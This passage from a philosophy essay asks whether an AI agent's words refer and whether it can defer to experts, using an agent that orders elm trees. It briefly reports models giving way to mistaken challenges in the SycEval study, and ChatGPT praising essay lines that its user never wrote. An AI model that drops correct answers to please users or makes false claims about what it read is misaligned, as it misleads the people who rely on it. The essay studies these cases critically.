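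On this view, an expert is useful in the way an instrument is. A nurse learns a patient's temperature by reading a thermometer, but "temperature" doesn't come to mean whatever the thermometer shows. If the thermometer is broken, she has a false belief about the temperature. The woman who wants artichokes uses the grocer similarly, and could have used a plant-recognition app instead. This explains why the distracted grocer doesn't change what her word refers to. It would also suit a defender of success semantics, since the grocer would contribute to her success but not to the content of her belief.

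An example from Engelhardt, who wasn't discussing Fodor, raises a problem for the comparison with instruments. "Fruit" has a botanical sense and a legal one. In the United States the legal term excludes tomatoes, which are fruit to a botanist, and in the European Union it includes carrots, which aren't. Someone who has to write "fruit" on a customs form may know neither classification. A botanist and a customs official would each answer his question reliably, but they would disagree about a crate of tomatoes. Before he can use either of them as an instrument, something has to determine whether his word has the botanical sense or the legal one. According to Engelhardt, speakers defer to legal authorities for the legal term and to botanists for the botanical one.

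Fodor could reply that "fruit" is two words with one spelling, each connected with its own set of things. On this view, the importer's readiness to ask an official merely connects him with the legal set, as eyesight connects people with colours without being part of the meaning of "red". But eyesight detects something that is there anyway, whereas an official's ruling that carrots are fruit makes them fruit in law. So, at least for this word, whom speakers treat as the authority seems to matter to the meaning. The case against Fodor is weaker for "elm", since elms are a natural group that botanists discovered and any good test should pick out the same trees. "Arthritis" falls in between, because doctors discover what is wrong with a thigh but partly decide how to classify it.

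### Relying on someone's work and relying on their word

Putnam noted that the division of linguistic labour rests on an ordinary division of labour. The two are easy to confuse because an expert often both does the work and knows what the word applies to. O'Madagain's definition of a deferential belief doesn't specify how someone else's mind comes to fix the content. An account of deference should explain this more fully without requiring too much of the speaker.

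Philosophers disagree about how much borrowing reference should require. Friend and Ludlow (2003), in *Disagreement and Deference*, present the dispute as a conversation. One character, Harvey, holds that a speaker must have a reason for following some people rather than others. If Richie follows men in leather jackets on what counts as "cool" merely because nature wired him to, Harvey doesn't think he is deferring at all. Another character, Calliope, imagines a community that evolution has wired to recognise real experts, perhaps by their pointy heads, and defer to them. She sees no reason why that shouldn't be enough. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, whom Engelhardt quotes, requires even less. She holds that experts can determine the content of someone's belief about arthritis even if he thinks he knows perfectly well what arthritis is and has no intention of deferring.

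Harvey's requirement is too strong for small children, who learn words long before they can assess anyone's credentials. But mere copying is too little. A parrot that says "elm" whenever its owner does isn't making a mistake if it says it in front of a beech. What Burge's patient has, and the parrot lacks, is that his use of the word can be wrong by other people's standard. So we can say that a speaker defers to a group on a word if:

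- she uses it as a word she shares with them, and isn't giving it a new use of her own, as the aardvark's owner does with "Napoleon";
- where she would apply it differently from them, their considered use settles what it refers to, and she is the one who is mistaken.

The word "considered" allows for experts who make mistakes, like the distracted grocer. Accepting correction is good evidence that a speaker meets the second condition, but a stubborn speaker who rejects the doctor's correction could still be wrong about arthritis. If a speaker's word gets its reference only through deference, her reference is borrowed.

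Neither condition requires anyone to do work for the speaker. When Putnam writes "elm" in an essay, the word refers to elms even though nobody has to find or plant one for him, so a speaker can defer without relying on anyone's labour. A speaker can also rely on someone's labour without deferring to them. Suppose a botanist with a broken leg sends her nephew to cut a twig from an elm. She depends on his legs and his eyes, since he decides which tree to cut. If he comes back with a beech twig, he has made the mistake, and her word "elm" meant what it always did. The nephew defers to her, even though he does the work and picks the tree. Someone who can't recognise artichokes relies on a grocer for both the work and the reference. Whether the clerk who fills an agent's order is more like the grocer or the nephew depends partly on whether a language model can meet the two conditions at all.

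## Can an agent built on a language model defer to anyone?

The two conditions for deference are using a word as a shared one and being answerable to other people's considered use of it. Small children meet both, but parrots don't. A language model is harder to place because it uses "elm" far better than a parrot could, but it isn't obvious that a program can use a word as a shared one.

### Luke and the ants

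Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that deferring to other people may not require much. They adapt an example from Putnam. At a picnic, some ants happen to crawl through the sand in a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student called Luke texts the same sentence to someone. Luke has made a claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, though a false one, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants haven't made a claim about anyone.

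Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article about him, and the sentence was false of Peano but true of Gödel. Luke couldn't tell the two men apart, and he has no other substantive beliefs about Peano. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

If engineers train a language model on the same article, it may produce the same sentence. The model has no reliable information about Peano, but neither does Luke, so that can't be what stops the model's word from referring. The sceptics object that a model learns only patterns among words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in the training text have a history of use, which connects "Peano" with Peano whether or not the model has access to that history. Luke has no access to it either, since he wrongly thinks it leads back to the person who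 proved the theorem.

The argument then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. This is the central question of an earlier version, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), also called *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They argue for membership on the grounds that models such as ChatGPT use language in apparently ordinary ways. By itself this is weak evidence, because a good imitation of a member would do the same. Their replies to the reasons for excluding models are stronger. For example, one might require a member to draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but connections between words are exactly what a language model learns.

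They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he had joined the community and could refer to things outside the chamber. This is a good reply to the claim that isolation rules out reference. But Izzy has a human mind and presumably wants to get out, so the example leaves open whether a model has everything else that membership requires.

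Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only whether the words refer. They set aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to something by using them, as a speaker does. The history of a word also gives a natural explanation of why a model's word sometimes refers to nothing. When the model that ran Anthropic's office shop wrote about "Sarah" at Andon Labs, its use of the name didn't lead back to any member of staff.

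### An intention or a design?

Kripke required a speaker to have the right history with a name and also to intend to keep its reference the same. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention must be "lightweight", because children refer to things long before they can think about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a language model could have such an intention.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, grants the sceptic that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but argues that the names they produce refer anyway. He first asks when a speaker must intend to keep a name's reference the same. Someone who has known the name "Barack Obama" for years usually says it without thinking about this, and the name keeps its reference unless she decides to use it differently. So after learning a name, a speaker only has to lack a contrary intention, and a system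 with no intentions can't have one.

Learning the name is the harder part. Koch agrees that merely starting to use a name doesn't make someone part of the chain, and that something has to connect her use with the use she heard. In people an intention makes this connection, and he argues that in a language model the design does. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in documents that people wrote, so its builders have made it apply words as those documents do. Kripke wanted to exclude speakers who knowingly depart from the use they heard, and building a system that doesn't depart from that use is a way to do this without requiring an intention.

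Koch extends the argument from names to kind terms such as "elm tree", since Kripke thought that these words pass from speaker to speaker as names do. He also thinks the argument works on Evans's view, according to which a name refers to the main source of the information that people associate with it. Koch suggests that, for a model, this information could be stored data about which words tend to surround the name. The data come from human writing, so they have the same source as the writers' beliefs about Obama.

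In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a reply to Koch, Green doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models represent words by their statistical distribution, which may not be how children learn them, and a model that has only text can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch could answer that only the reference has to stay the same, and two speakers can mean the same thing by "red" after learning it very differently. Green's other objection is more serious. Suppose a woman mentions Barack Obama several times and then says she never intended to refer to anyone. She would meet Koch's condition for later uses, because she had no contrary intention, but we would doubt that she had been talking about Obama. Green thinks speakers need an intention to follow earlier use, though it can be implicit. If so, a model that has no intentions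 fails to refer every time it uses a word, whatever happened in training.

### What weak deference leaves out

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make the requirement explicit by separating two things that "deference" can mean:

- **Weak deference:** a speaker's word has its conventional meaning if she acquired it by interacting with a community that has a history of using it with that meaning.
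- **Deferential intention:** the speaker also intends, at least implicitly, to use the word as the people she got it from do.

A language model may well satisfy the first condition. But so does a man who calls his aardvark Napoleon, since he acquired the name from a community that uses it for the emperor, and weak deference gives the wrong result for him. This is a good reason to think the first condition is too weak as it stands. It doesn't show that the missing element has to be an intention, because Koch's requirement of continuity would also rule out the aardvark case.

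Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use ambiguity to argue for intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and understands her that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. If her intention settles which "bat" she used, and a model has no intentions, then nothing settles which one a model uses.

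They allow an exception. If Sita overhears "a bat is stuck in the window", doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, and reports that someone said it, the original speaker's intention settles the meaning of her report. They think this is rare in ordinary conversation, but it is normal for an agent that passes on requests. Suppose a householder asks for a plane, meaning the tree, and the agent writes "One plane for 14 Mill Road, please" to a garden centre that also sells carpenters' tools. If a carpenter's plane arrives, the householder can fairly complain that she ordered a tree. The agent's word takes its sense from her request, as Sita's does from the speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar allowance when they say that a model's word "tall" is indeterminate unless it depends on something in the user's prompt. They could still insist that the agent, unlike Sita,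 only repeats the word without deferring to anyone.

On their account, an implicit intention requires no inner speech. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept leads her to speak. They give several reasons why a language model has nothing comparable. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces chosen for efficient processing and often smaller than a word. Each token gets the same number wherever it occurs, so "bat" enters the model in the same form in both senses. Training then adjusts the model to predict tokens, and the same kind of model can learn to predict protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in it encodes the information that its tokens are words.

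The point about tokens is true of a model's input but much less convincing for the processing that follows. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model. As BERT processes a sentence, it computes a new set of numbers for each word based on the context, and for an ambiguous word these numbers form separate clusters for the different senses. So something in a model can separate the senses of a word, as Sita's two concepts do. This weakens the argument from ambiguity, but a sceptic can accept it and still say that the clusters distinguish two ways of using the word without connecting either to animals.

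Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same, a model trained on them would end up identical to one trained on English. They use this against the claim that models are sensitive to whether a text can be understood. If it were used as an argument that a model's words don't refer, it would also imply that Putnam's words don't refer, because he and his copy on Twin Earth are identical inside too. An externalist expects the two models' words to refer to different things even though the models are identical.

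In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) disputes an earlier step. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which concerns why one thing happened rather than another, to argue that a word's history doesn't in general ground its reference. Striking one match and not another explains why only the first lit, but the first also needed oxygen to light. Similarly, history might explain why "elm" refers to elms here and to beeches on Twin Earth, while something both communities share, perhaps their intentions, makes it possible for either word to refer at all. A model could then have the right history but lack what the communities share. If Ostertag is right, models' words may still refer, but their history isn't enough to show it.

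### Two ways to settle for less

Mitchell Green, who criticised Koch's argument, thinks there is a shorter way to much the same conclusion. He uses J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language, with its vocabulary and grammar. Green can perform a phatic act by saying the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he treats it as a sentence with a noun and a verb. He has then produced a true or false sentence about a dog barking. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because Swahili grammar had no effect on where it fell.

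There is strong evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar. Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts, so their words are real words with their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether a model understands anything or can make a promise. His argument also covers words such as "and" and "not", which Koch's argument leaves out because they don't name anything.

A phatic act, in which a speaker utters words as words of a particular language, is enough to make an agent's order an order for an elm, in the sense that that is what the English sentence means. It also partly meets the two conditions for deference. Someone who only recites a Swahili sentence has no use of "mbwa" of his own to compete with the community's, so the community's use is the only standard available. However, the agent also decides which nursery to write to and whether a photograph shows what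 it ordered, and it can apply "elm" wrongly in doing so. A phatic act doesn't require the speaker to treat anyone else's use as a standard in such cases.

Another modest position is that the intention comes from the people who built the system. Software assembles the station announcement "The 10:15 to Leeds is delayed" from recorded pieces. Perhaps nobody intended that exact sentence, but the engineers meant "Leeds" to name the city, so the announcement is about the city. The designers of a language model likewise intend it to write English that people can use, and one could say that its words get their reference from that intention. The designers needn't have heard of every word, as long as they want the words to keep the reference they have in English.

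Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a limited version of this kind of derived meaning. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, because it preserves what Carson wrote. They deny that this applies to language models, which don't reproduce a text with its meaning intact. The station announcement is closer to a model's output because it is also a new sentence, though its engineers chose each piece and a model's designers didn't. The designers' general intention also doesn't settle which sense of "plane" the model is using, because they want it to be able to use both. If this account is right, the borrowed reference comes from the designers' deference, and the agent itself defers to nobody.

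### A chatbot with a task in the world

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, whose statement of the grounding problem Koch quotes, have cautioned that links inherited from training text may not be enough for reference. The system may also need functions that involve the world. This condition concerns what the system is for and whether doing that job well depends on things outside the text, so it is different from an intention to defer.

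*Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (Butlin, 2021) compares the language model GPT-3 with an imagined medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a likely way, which required information about words. It answered 64.3% of the questions correctly in one trivia test, but Butlin thinks it did so by producing likely word sequences, since true sentences are often common ones. The chatbot, however, has to find out what is wrong with the patient. If it records a red patch on the patient's calf that isn't there, its advice will probably be bad. Its success depends on skin and rashes, so Butlin expects it to represent them.

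This is close to success semantics, and Butlin adds social externalism. His test for deference is whether a system is disposed to change how it uses a word to match expert use. Suppose the chatbot knows that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin and applies the word to marks from a felt-tip pen. If the patient corrects it, it should stop calling them tattoos. A chatbot that didn't adjust would do its job badly, so Butlin expects a good one to meet the test.

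He doesn't think the chatbot's lack of senses prevents this. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English. A chatbot that has never had a headache could still have the concept of one.

Butlin's chatbot depends on other people in some of the same ways as the elm agent. It learns about the rash from the patient, who is a reporter in the terms used here, and Butlin mentions that it might alert the emergency services, who would then act on its words. An agent that orders trees has as good a claim to having a task in the world as the chatbot does. It succeeds only if an elm ends up at 14 Mill Road, so it has a use for information about trees, addresses and deliveries, even though somebody else does the digging.

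The argument's weak point is that it's unclear whose function this is. Butlin counts only what he calls proper functions, the intended uses that shaped how something was made. Opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver doesn't change what screwdrivers are for. Likewise, a householder who tells a general-purpose model to order an elm may be giving it a task that played no part in its making. If its developers trained it on people's approval of its answers, its proper function might have more to do with getting approval than with ordering trees.

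One reply is that the agent includes the software around the model, such as its supplier list and delivery records. If that software exists to get things delivered, the whole system has that function. Another reply is that developers can train a model on tasks whose results somebody checks, in which case the world has helped to shape the model too. The argument therefore applies rather well to a purpose-built ordering agent, and much less well to a model that someone has connected to an email account for one afternoon. In both cases, a function shows only what information would be useful to the system. Whether the system actually keeps track of elms depends on how it works.

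### Correcting the agent

We can try Butlin's test on an actual agent. Suppose the agent asks the clerk which trees in the rows are elms and orders from those. This suggests that it holds its use of "elm" to an outside standard, though it might ask only because customers in its training text asked such questions. Its responses to corrections are more informative, especially when some of the corrections are mistaken.

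| What somebody tells the agent | A speaker who defers | A system that agrees with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk rightly says that the tree in the photograph is a hornbeam | Accepts the correction | Accepts the correction |
| The householder says that elms have needles | Keeps its use, or checks with someone who knows | Accepts the correction |
| A salesman asks it to call every sapling an elm because elms sell better | Goes on calling hornbeams hornbeams | Calls them all elms |

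The test in the first row can't distinguish deference from mere agreement, because both lead to the right answer, but the other tests can. An agent that never gave way would pass the second and third tests but fail the first, so all of them are necessary.

Whether an agent defers also depends on what it does after it accepts a correction. Burge's patient concluded that he had been mistaken about his thigh and asked what else might be wrong with it. An agent that defers should likewise treat its earlier order confirmation as an error and look again at other trees it had called elms. An agent that merely complies may change one sentence and leave the rest of its records unchanged. Koch notes that most current models don't add what users tell them to their training data, so the agent would need to keep notes to use the word better in later conversations.

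*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when they are contradicted. It put mathematical and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then challenged their answers, arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong one if it had been right. Some challenges simply said that the answer was incorrect, while others gave a justification or a citation. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Challenges with citations had the highest rate of changes from right to wrong.

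The changes for the better are consistent with a system that defers, but also with one that agrees with everybody. The changes for the worse are more informative, and they look like compliance. The result about citations is harder to interpret. It suggests that the models respond to signs of expertise, as people who rely on experts must, and a person might also give way to a convincing false reference. But deference ties a word to the considered use of people who know, and a system that follows anything that looks like a citation will often fail to follow those people. These models are also no longer new, and later ones may behave differently.

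The questions in the study were about mathematics and medicine, not about which things a word applies to. Someone can give in on a medical question without changing what she means by "diabetes", just as she might agree that elms have needles to end an argument. The researchers could count the changed answers as errors only by giving the words in them their ordinary meanings. If a model's "elm" came to refer to whatever the last user said it did, its statement that elms have needles would no longer be a mistake about elms.

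## If a person carries out the request, does the agent borrow its reference from that person?

An agent could borrow the reference of "elm" from English speakers in general, who used the word before the agent sent any order. It could also borrow it from the clerk who reads the order, since the clerk picks the tree. The two kinds of deference usually give the same answer, because most clerks use "elm" as everyone else does, and success semantics usually gives that answer too. The four invented cases below separate the three accounts by changing what the other person knows. They assume that an agent can defer at least in the weak sense, meaning that it acquired its words from people who already used them.

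### A parcel with a number

Suppose an agent asks a courier to take parcel 88213 from a depot to 14 Mill Road. The courier finds the label with those digits and delivers the parcel without knowing what is inside.

The number refers to this parcel because the delivery company gave it that number when somebody handed it in. The agent uses the number as the company does, so it defers to a community, although a very small one. The courier can bring the wrong parcel by confusing 88213 with 88231, which would be impossible if the number referred to whatever she took it for. Even if only her considered use counts, and not her slips, the company is still the authority, because her considered use is to follow its labels.

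Success semantics also implies that the agent doesn't borrow its reference from the courier, even though the delivery depends on her work. The delivery succeeds partly because of facts about this parcel, such as which shelf it is on. The agent can also track the parcel, insure it or look up its weight on the company's website, all without the courier. If the agent chose the parcel's number and printed the label itself, the courier and the depot staff borrow their reference from the agent when they use the number.

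### An agent that can't tell elms from beeches

Suppose the agent orders an elm but can't tell an elm from a beech, either in photographs or by description. (Current models could probably list several differences, so this ignorance is hypothetical.) The clerk knows the difference and sends an elm.

Here "elm" refers to elms on all three accounts. English speakers and this clerk both use the word for elms, and orders for elms succeed because of elms, whichever nursery fills them. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, gives a version of the community account that doesn't require the agent to have beliefs or intentions. She thinks that human meaning comes both from what speakers believe and intend and from the language they use, while for language models it comes only from the language.

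The accounts disagree about why the word refers to elms. If the word got its reference from the clerk, that reference would depend on who happened to open the email. The same word, sent in one message to three nurseries, could then refer to three kinds of tree if the clerks used it differently.

People do sometimes borrow reference from one person. O'Madagain describes someone who hears from a reliable inhabitant of Leipzig that the linden trees there are lovely. He doesn't know which trees are lindens, so he asks around when he arrives. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that the Leipziger's belief fixes what "linden trees" refers to in the belief the visitor acquires. But the visitor got the words from the Leipziger, whereas the agent already had "elm" from its training text and the householder's request, and passed it on to the clerk. If the agent borrowed "elm" from any one person,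 the householder would be a better candidate than the clerk.

The clerk could decide what "elm" refers to if the agent wrote "one of whatever you call an elm, please". An ordinary order isn't worded that way, and the clerk doesn't decide what it means, just as the grocer doesn't decide what "artichokes" means.

### A clerk who calls beeches "elms"

Suppose next that the clerk learned the names "elm" and "beech" the wrong way round. The agent orders an elm, and a beech arrives tagged "elm".

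If the agent defers to the community, the order was for an elm and the clerk filled it incorrectly. If it defers to this clerk, the order was for a beech, the clerk filled it correctly, and the householder has no reason to complain, which is hard to believe. Like Burge's patient, the clerk presumably means to use "elm" in its ordinary sense, and on seeing a botany book would correct the tags rather than insist that the word means something different at the nursery.

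The implications of success semantics depend on the agent's other orders. If most of them go to other nurseries, elms explain the successes, and the beech is a failure. If every order goes to this clerk and the householders want elms, Blackburn's Fundamental Schema has no successes to explain, except possible ones at other nurseries. If a platform counts every tree that a householder accepts as a success, a rule based on the platform's records would make "elm" refer to beeches.

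The case is different when the clerk uses a word as people normally do where the clerk lives. In Britain, a sycamore is a kind of maple, but in North America the word usually refers to a plane tree. Suppose a British woman buys a house in Ohio and asks her agent for a sycamore, and a local nursery sends a plane tree. The clerk hasn't misused the word. Mandelkern and Linzen, crediting a reviewer, note that language models might belong to many speech communities because their training text comes from many, which could make their reference indeterminate. They add that the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale. Here the householder's own use could settle the reference, because the agent is passing on her request. But one could argue that anyone who writes to a nursery in Ohio should expect people to read the words as Ohioans do. The clerk's honesty and knowledge of trees don't help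 to decide between these views. The agent could have avoided the problem by writing "Acer pseudoplatanus".

### A name for a box

In the last case, the clerk writes to the agent that an unlabeled box has turned up behind the greenhouse. The agent answers, "Let's call that box Wendell. Please keep Wendell dry until Friday." Only the clerk has seen the box.

The community doesn't use "Wendell" for this box, so the agent can't borrow that use. It does use "that" and "box", and those words seem to pick out the box in the clerk's email. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a similar conversation, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. Readers naturally take "those pieces" and "them" in the chatbot's replies to refer to her essays, although the chatbot hadn't read them. If ordinary English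 and the context are enough for "that box" to refer, perhaps the agent's sentence can also give the box a name. But Kripke's baptism involves a person who means to name a thing, and it is controversial whether an agent can do that.

The clerk matters more here than in the other cases. If the clerk had written about a different box, "Wendell" would have referred to that one. In Evans's terms, the clerk is a producer of the name, having dealt with the box itself, and the agent is only a consumer, even though it invented the name. The agent's reference depends on the clerk's original contact with the box, but not on the clerk's present understanding. If the clerk mixes up two boxes on Thursday and keeps the wrong one dry, "Wendell" still refers to the original box, and the clerk has made a mistake about it.

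Success semantics is hard to apply while every request about Wendell goes through the same clerk, because there is no other intermediary to compare with the clerk. But if the clerk writes "Wendell" on the lid, a colleague can also weigh the box or move it to the shed when the agent asks. These requests succeed because of facts about the box, whoever carries them out.

The case is a version of the "novel reference problem" that Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise against a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but adds no reference of its own. They call an inscription's reference basic if an author with beliefs, desires and intentions produced the inscription directly, and derivative if it depends on such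 an original. "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet derivatively, even if the page blew into a broken copier and was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence from a language model can also have derivative meaning, because the model takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on how people combine them.

A new name for a new thing can't get its reference from earlier uses of the name. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a name for him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary whose life matches Robespierre's. In another, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody else has seen the picture, so the model can't be borrowing anyone's contact with it. The name "Wendell" is less of a problem for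 bibliotechnism, because a person had found the box before the agent named it.

A bibliotechnist could look for the missing intentions in the people around the model. Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising candidate is the reader, who in the case of the box is the clerk. They object that this makes meaning too easy to acquire. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before it rains, a listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it still wouldn't be the English word. A defender could answer that the clerk learns from the agent's message and also adopts the name and uses it in reply. That describes how the name comes into use between them, but it doesn't explain what "Wendell" referred to before the clerk read the message.

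An agent's words might also get their reference from the people who built the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human communication chains, but allows that its outputs can have meaning and truth-value, and its subtitle mentions "Design Intention". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the builders' purpose could fully explain reference. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model's names referred.

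They conclude that novel reference is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If models have these, ordinary theories of naming apply to them and the problem disappears. The argument relies partly on interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Someone who thinks an intention requires more than this can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers, but would then be rejecting what most readers would say about it.

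### Does the clerk do all the work?

A sceptic can accept everything so far about the elm order and still think that the agent's own content does nothing to explain why the order succeeded. The clerk saw the word "elm", knew which trees it stands for and fetched one, and would have done the same if the order had come from a machine that printed random words. So the clerk's understanding explains the success, and we don't need to suppose that the agent's word meant anything to the agent, or even that it referred.

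Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument helps the sceptic. In the version of their paper titled *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, they argue that readers can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from meaningless outputs. People learn from smoke that there is a fire, although smoke isn't a word. A reader's success therefore doesn't prove that the text was meaningful.

But the clerk responds to the order by understanding its content, which is not how people respond to smoke. The clerk would also send an elm in answer to "Ulmus" or "the tree that Dutch elm disease kills", and a French clerk would send one in answer to "orme", though these messages look nothing alike. A clerk on Putnam's Twin Earth, where the names of the trees are swapped, would answer "elm" with a beech. This behaviour makes sense if the clerks respond to what the words mean in the language they share with the customer, and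 is hard to describe in terms of the shapes of the letters.

Real exchanges work the same way. Stone and Stojnić quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a children's camp on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen real options, and he enrolled his children in one. He could do this because the names referred to camps. Public meaning also explains failures. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that particular lines in her essay had stuck with it, and she pointed out that she hadn't written them. She could catch the mistake because ChatGPT's sentences had an ordinary meaning, on which they were false.

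The sceptic can grant all this and still object that the message's content may come from English, and that the agent has only put the words in an email. Stone and Stojnić think that output can be meaningful without a mind or intentions behind it, and they leave open whether Claude means anything by what it writes. To show that the agent's own use of "elm" contributes anything, we have to look at why the word was in the message.

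A printer that picks words at random can get one order right by luck. But if it can print only "elm" or "beech" and householders want each tree equally often, it will get about half of a long series of orders right. An agent that passes on what each householder asked for will get nearly all of them right, so something in the agent must distinguish the two words and match each to the right request.

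The agent still contributes little when it copies the householder's word. Suppose she asks instead for a tree that the caterpillars of the white-letter hairstreak can eat. She doesn't know which tree that is, and the clerk knows trees but not butterflies. The agent writes "elm". The clerk's understanding explains why an elm came in response to "elm", but the agent's link between the butterfly and the word explains why the order asked for the right tree. The order satisfies the householder only because elms do feed these caterpillars, so a fact about elms explains the success of what the agent contributed, even if the link is, as a sceptic may say, a mere association between words in the training text.

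If the objection worked, it would also show that people's words lack content in cases where we think they have it. When a doctor prescribes a medicine that she couldn't recognise, the pharmacist's knowledge explains why the patient leaves with the right tablets. We still think the doctor's word had content, because her knowledge explains why she wrote that word and not another. This would be true even if the pharmacist were only an instrument for her, as Fodor thought experts were. O'Madagain notes that social externalism usually counts as "passive" externalism, since other people affect what a thought refers to without doing any of the thinking.

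### A game with two trees and two words

It may be a mistake to ask whether the content belongs to the agent or to the person who carries out the request. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how signals could get meaning from the way senders and receivers use them together, without relying on an existing language.

In a simple version, a sender knows whether a householder wants an elm or a beech, and each is equally likely. The sender writes one of two words. The receiver sees the word but doesn't know the wish, and delivers one of the two trees. The sender and receiver each get 1 if the tree matches the wish and 0 otherwise.

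A rule for the sender gives a word for each wish, so there are four such rules. There are also four rules for the receiver, and so 16 pairs of rules. Only two pairs always succeed:

- Convention A: the sender writes "elm" for an elm and "beech" for a beech, and the receiver delivers an elm for "elm" and a beech for "beech".
- Convention B: the sender writes "beech" for an elm and "elm" for a beech, and the receiver delivers an elm for "beech" and a beech for "elm".

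The table gives the average payoff for some of the pairs.

| | Receiver follows A | Receiver follows B | Receiver always delivers an elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender follows A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sender follows B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sender always writes "elm" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nothing about the trees or the words makes either convention better, and under B "elm" is a perfectly good word for beeches. If the sender follows A and the receiver follows B, every delivery is wrong. The receiver would do better to ignore the requests and always deliver an elm, which would be right half the time.

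Lewis's players keep to a convention because each expects the other to. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), showed that much simpler players can reach one by trial and error. Suppose the sender has an urn for each wish, with one ball marked "elm" and one marked "beech" in each, and draws a ball to choose the word. The receiver has an urn for each word, with one ball for each tree. After every success, both put back the ball they drew and add another of the same kind. They begin by guessing, so half the deliveries are right. Suppose the first householder wants an elm, the sender draws "elm" and the receiver draws an elm. The next time somebody wants an elm, the chance of success is

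2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61.

The chance of getting a beech first falls to 5/12 (about 0.42), because "elm" now tends to bring elms whoever writes it. But Skyrms and his colleagues proved that in this game, when the two wishes are equally likely, the players end up with probability 1 in one of the two perfect conventions, though which one is a matter of chance.

Skyrms also measured the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. Under convention A, the word "elm" raises the probability that the householder wants an elm from 1/2 to 1. If the sender always writes "elm", the probability stays at 1/2 and the word carries no information. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a word carries information. If four householders in five wanted elms, a sender who always wrote "elm" and a receiver who always sent one would succeed 80% of the time without communicating.

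A signal carries information about both what the householder wants and what the receiver will do. When both players follow the same convention, these agree. When the sender follows A and the receiver follows B, "elm" means that the householder wants an elm and that a beech will arrive. This is like the case of the clerk with the swapped names, except that nobody is misusing a word. The sender's and receiver's habits don't fit together, but the game gives no reason to call either one wrong.

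### Who changes after a failure?

After a failed delivery, the sender and receiver will succeed from then on if exactly one of them switches convention, but they will fail again if both switch. If each switches independently with probability s, the chance that exactly one does is 2s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/2 when s = 1/2. They would do better to agree on which of them will always switch after a failure.

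An agent can adopt a person's wording without deferring to that person about what the words mean. Suppose the agent discovers that this clerk has swapped the names "elm" and "beech", and from then on writes "beech" to this clerk when it wants an elm. It gets its elms, but it still writes "elm" to the householder and to every other nursery, and its notes record that the clerk sent the wrong tree the first time. An agent that deferred would conclude that its first order had used the wrong word.

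The clerk may change instead. A clerk who reads the agent's complaint, looks up the trees in a book and corrects the tags has been persuaded by the agent but defers to botanists, who aren't players in the game. Or the clerk may leave the tags alone and remember what this customer likes, to keep the business. The game has the same payoffs in all these situations, so the payoffs can't show who defers. What the agent and the clerk each say about the first delivery is better evidence.

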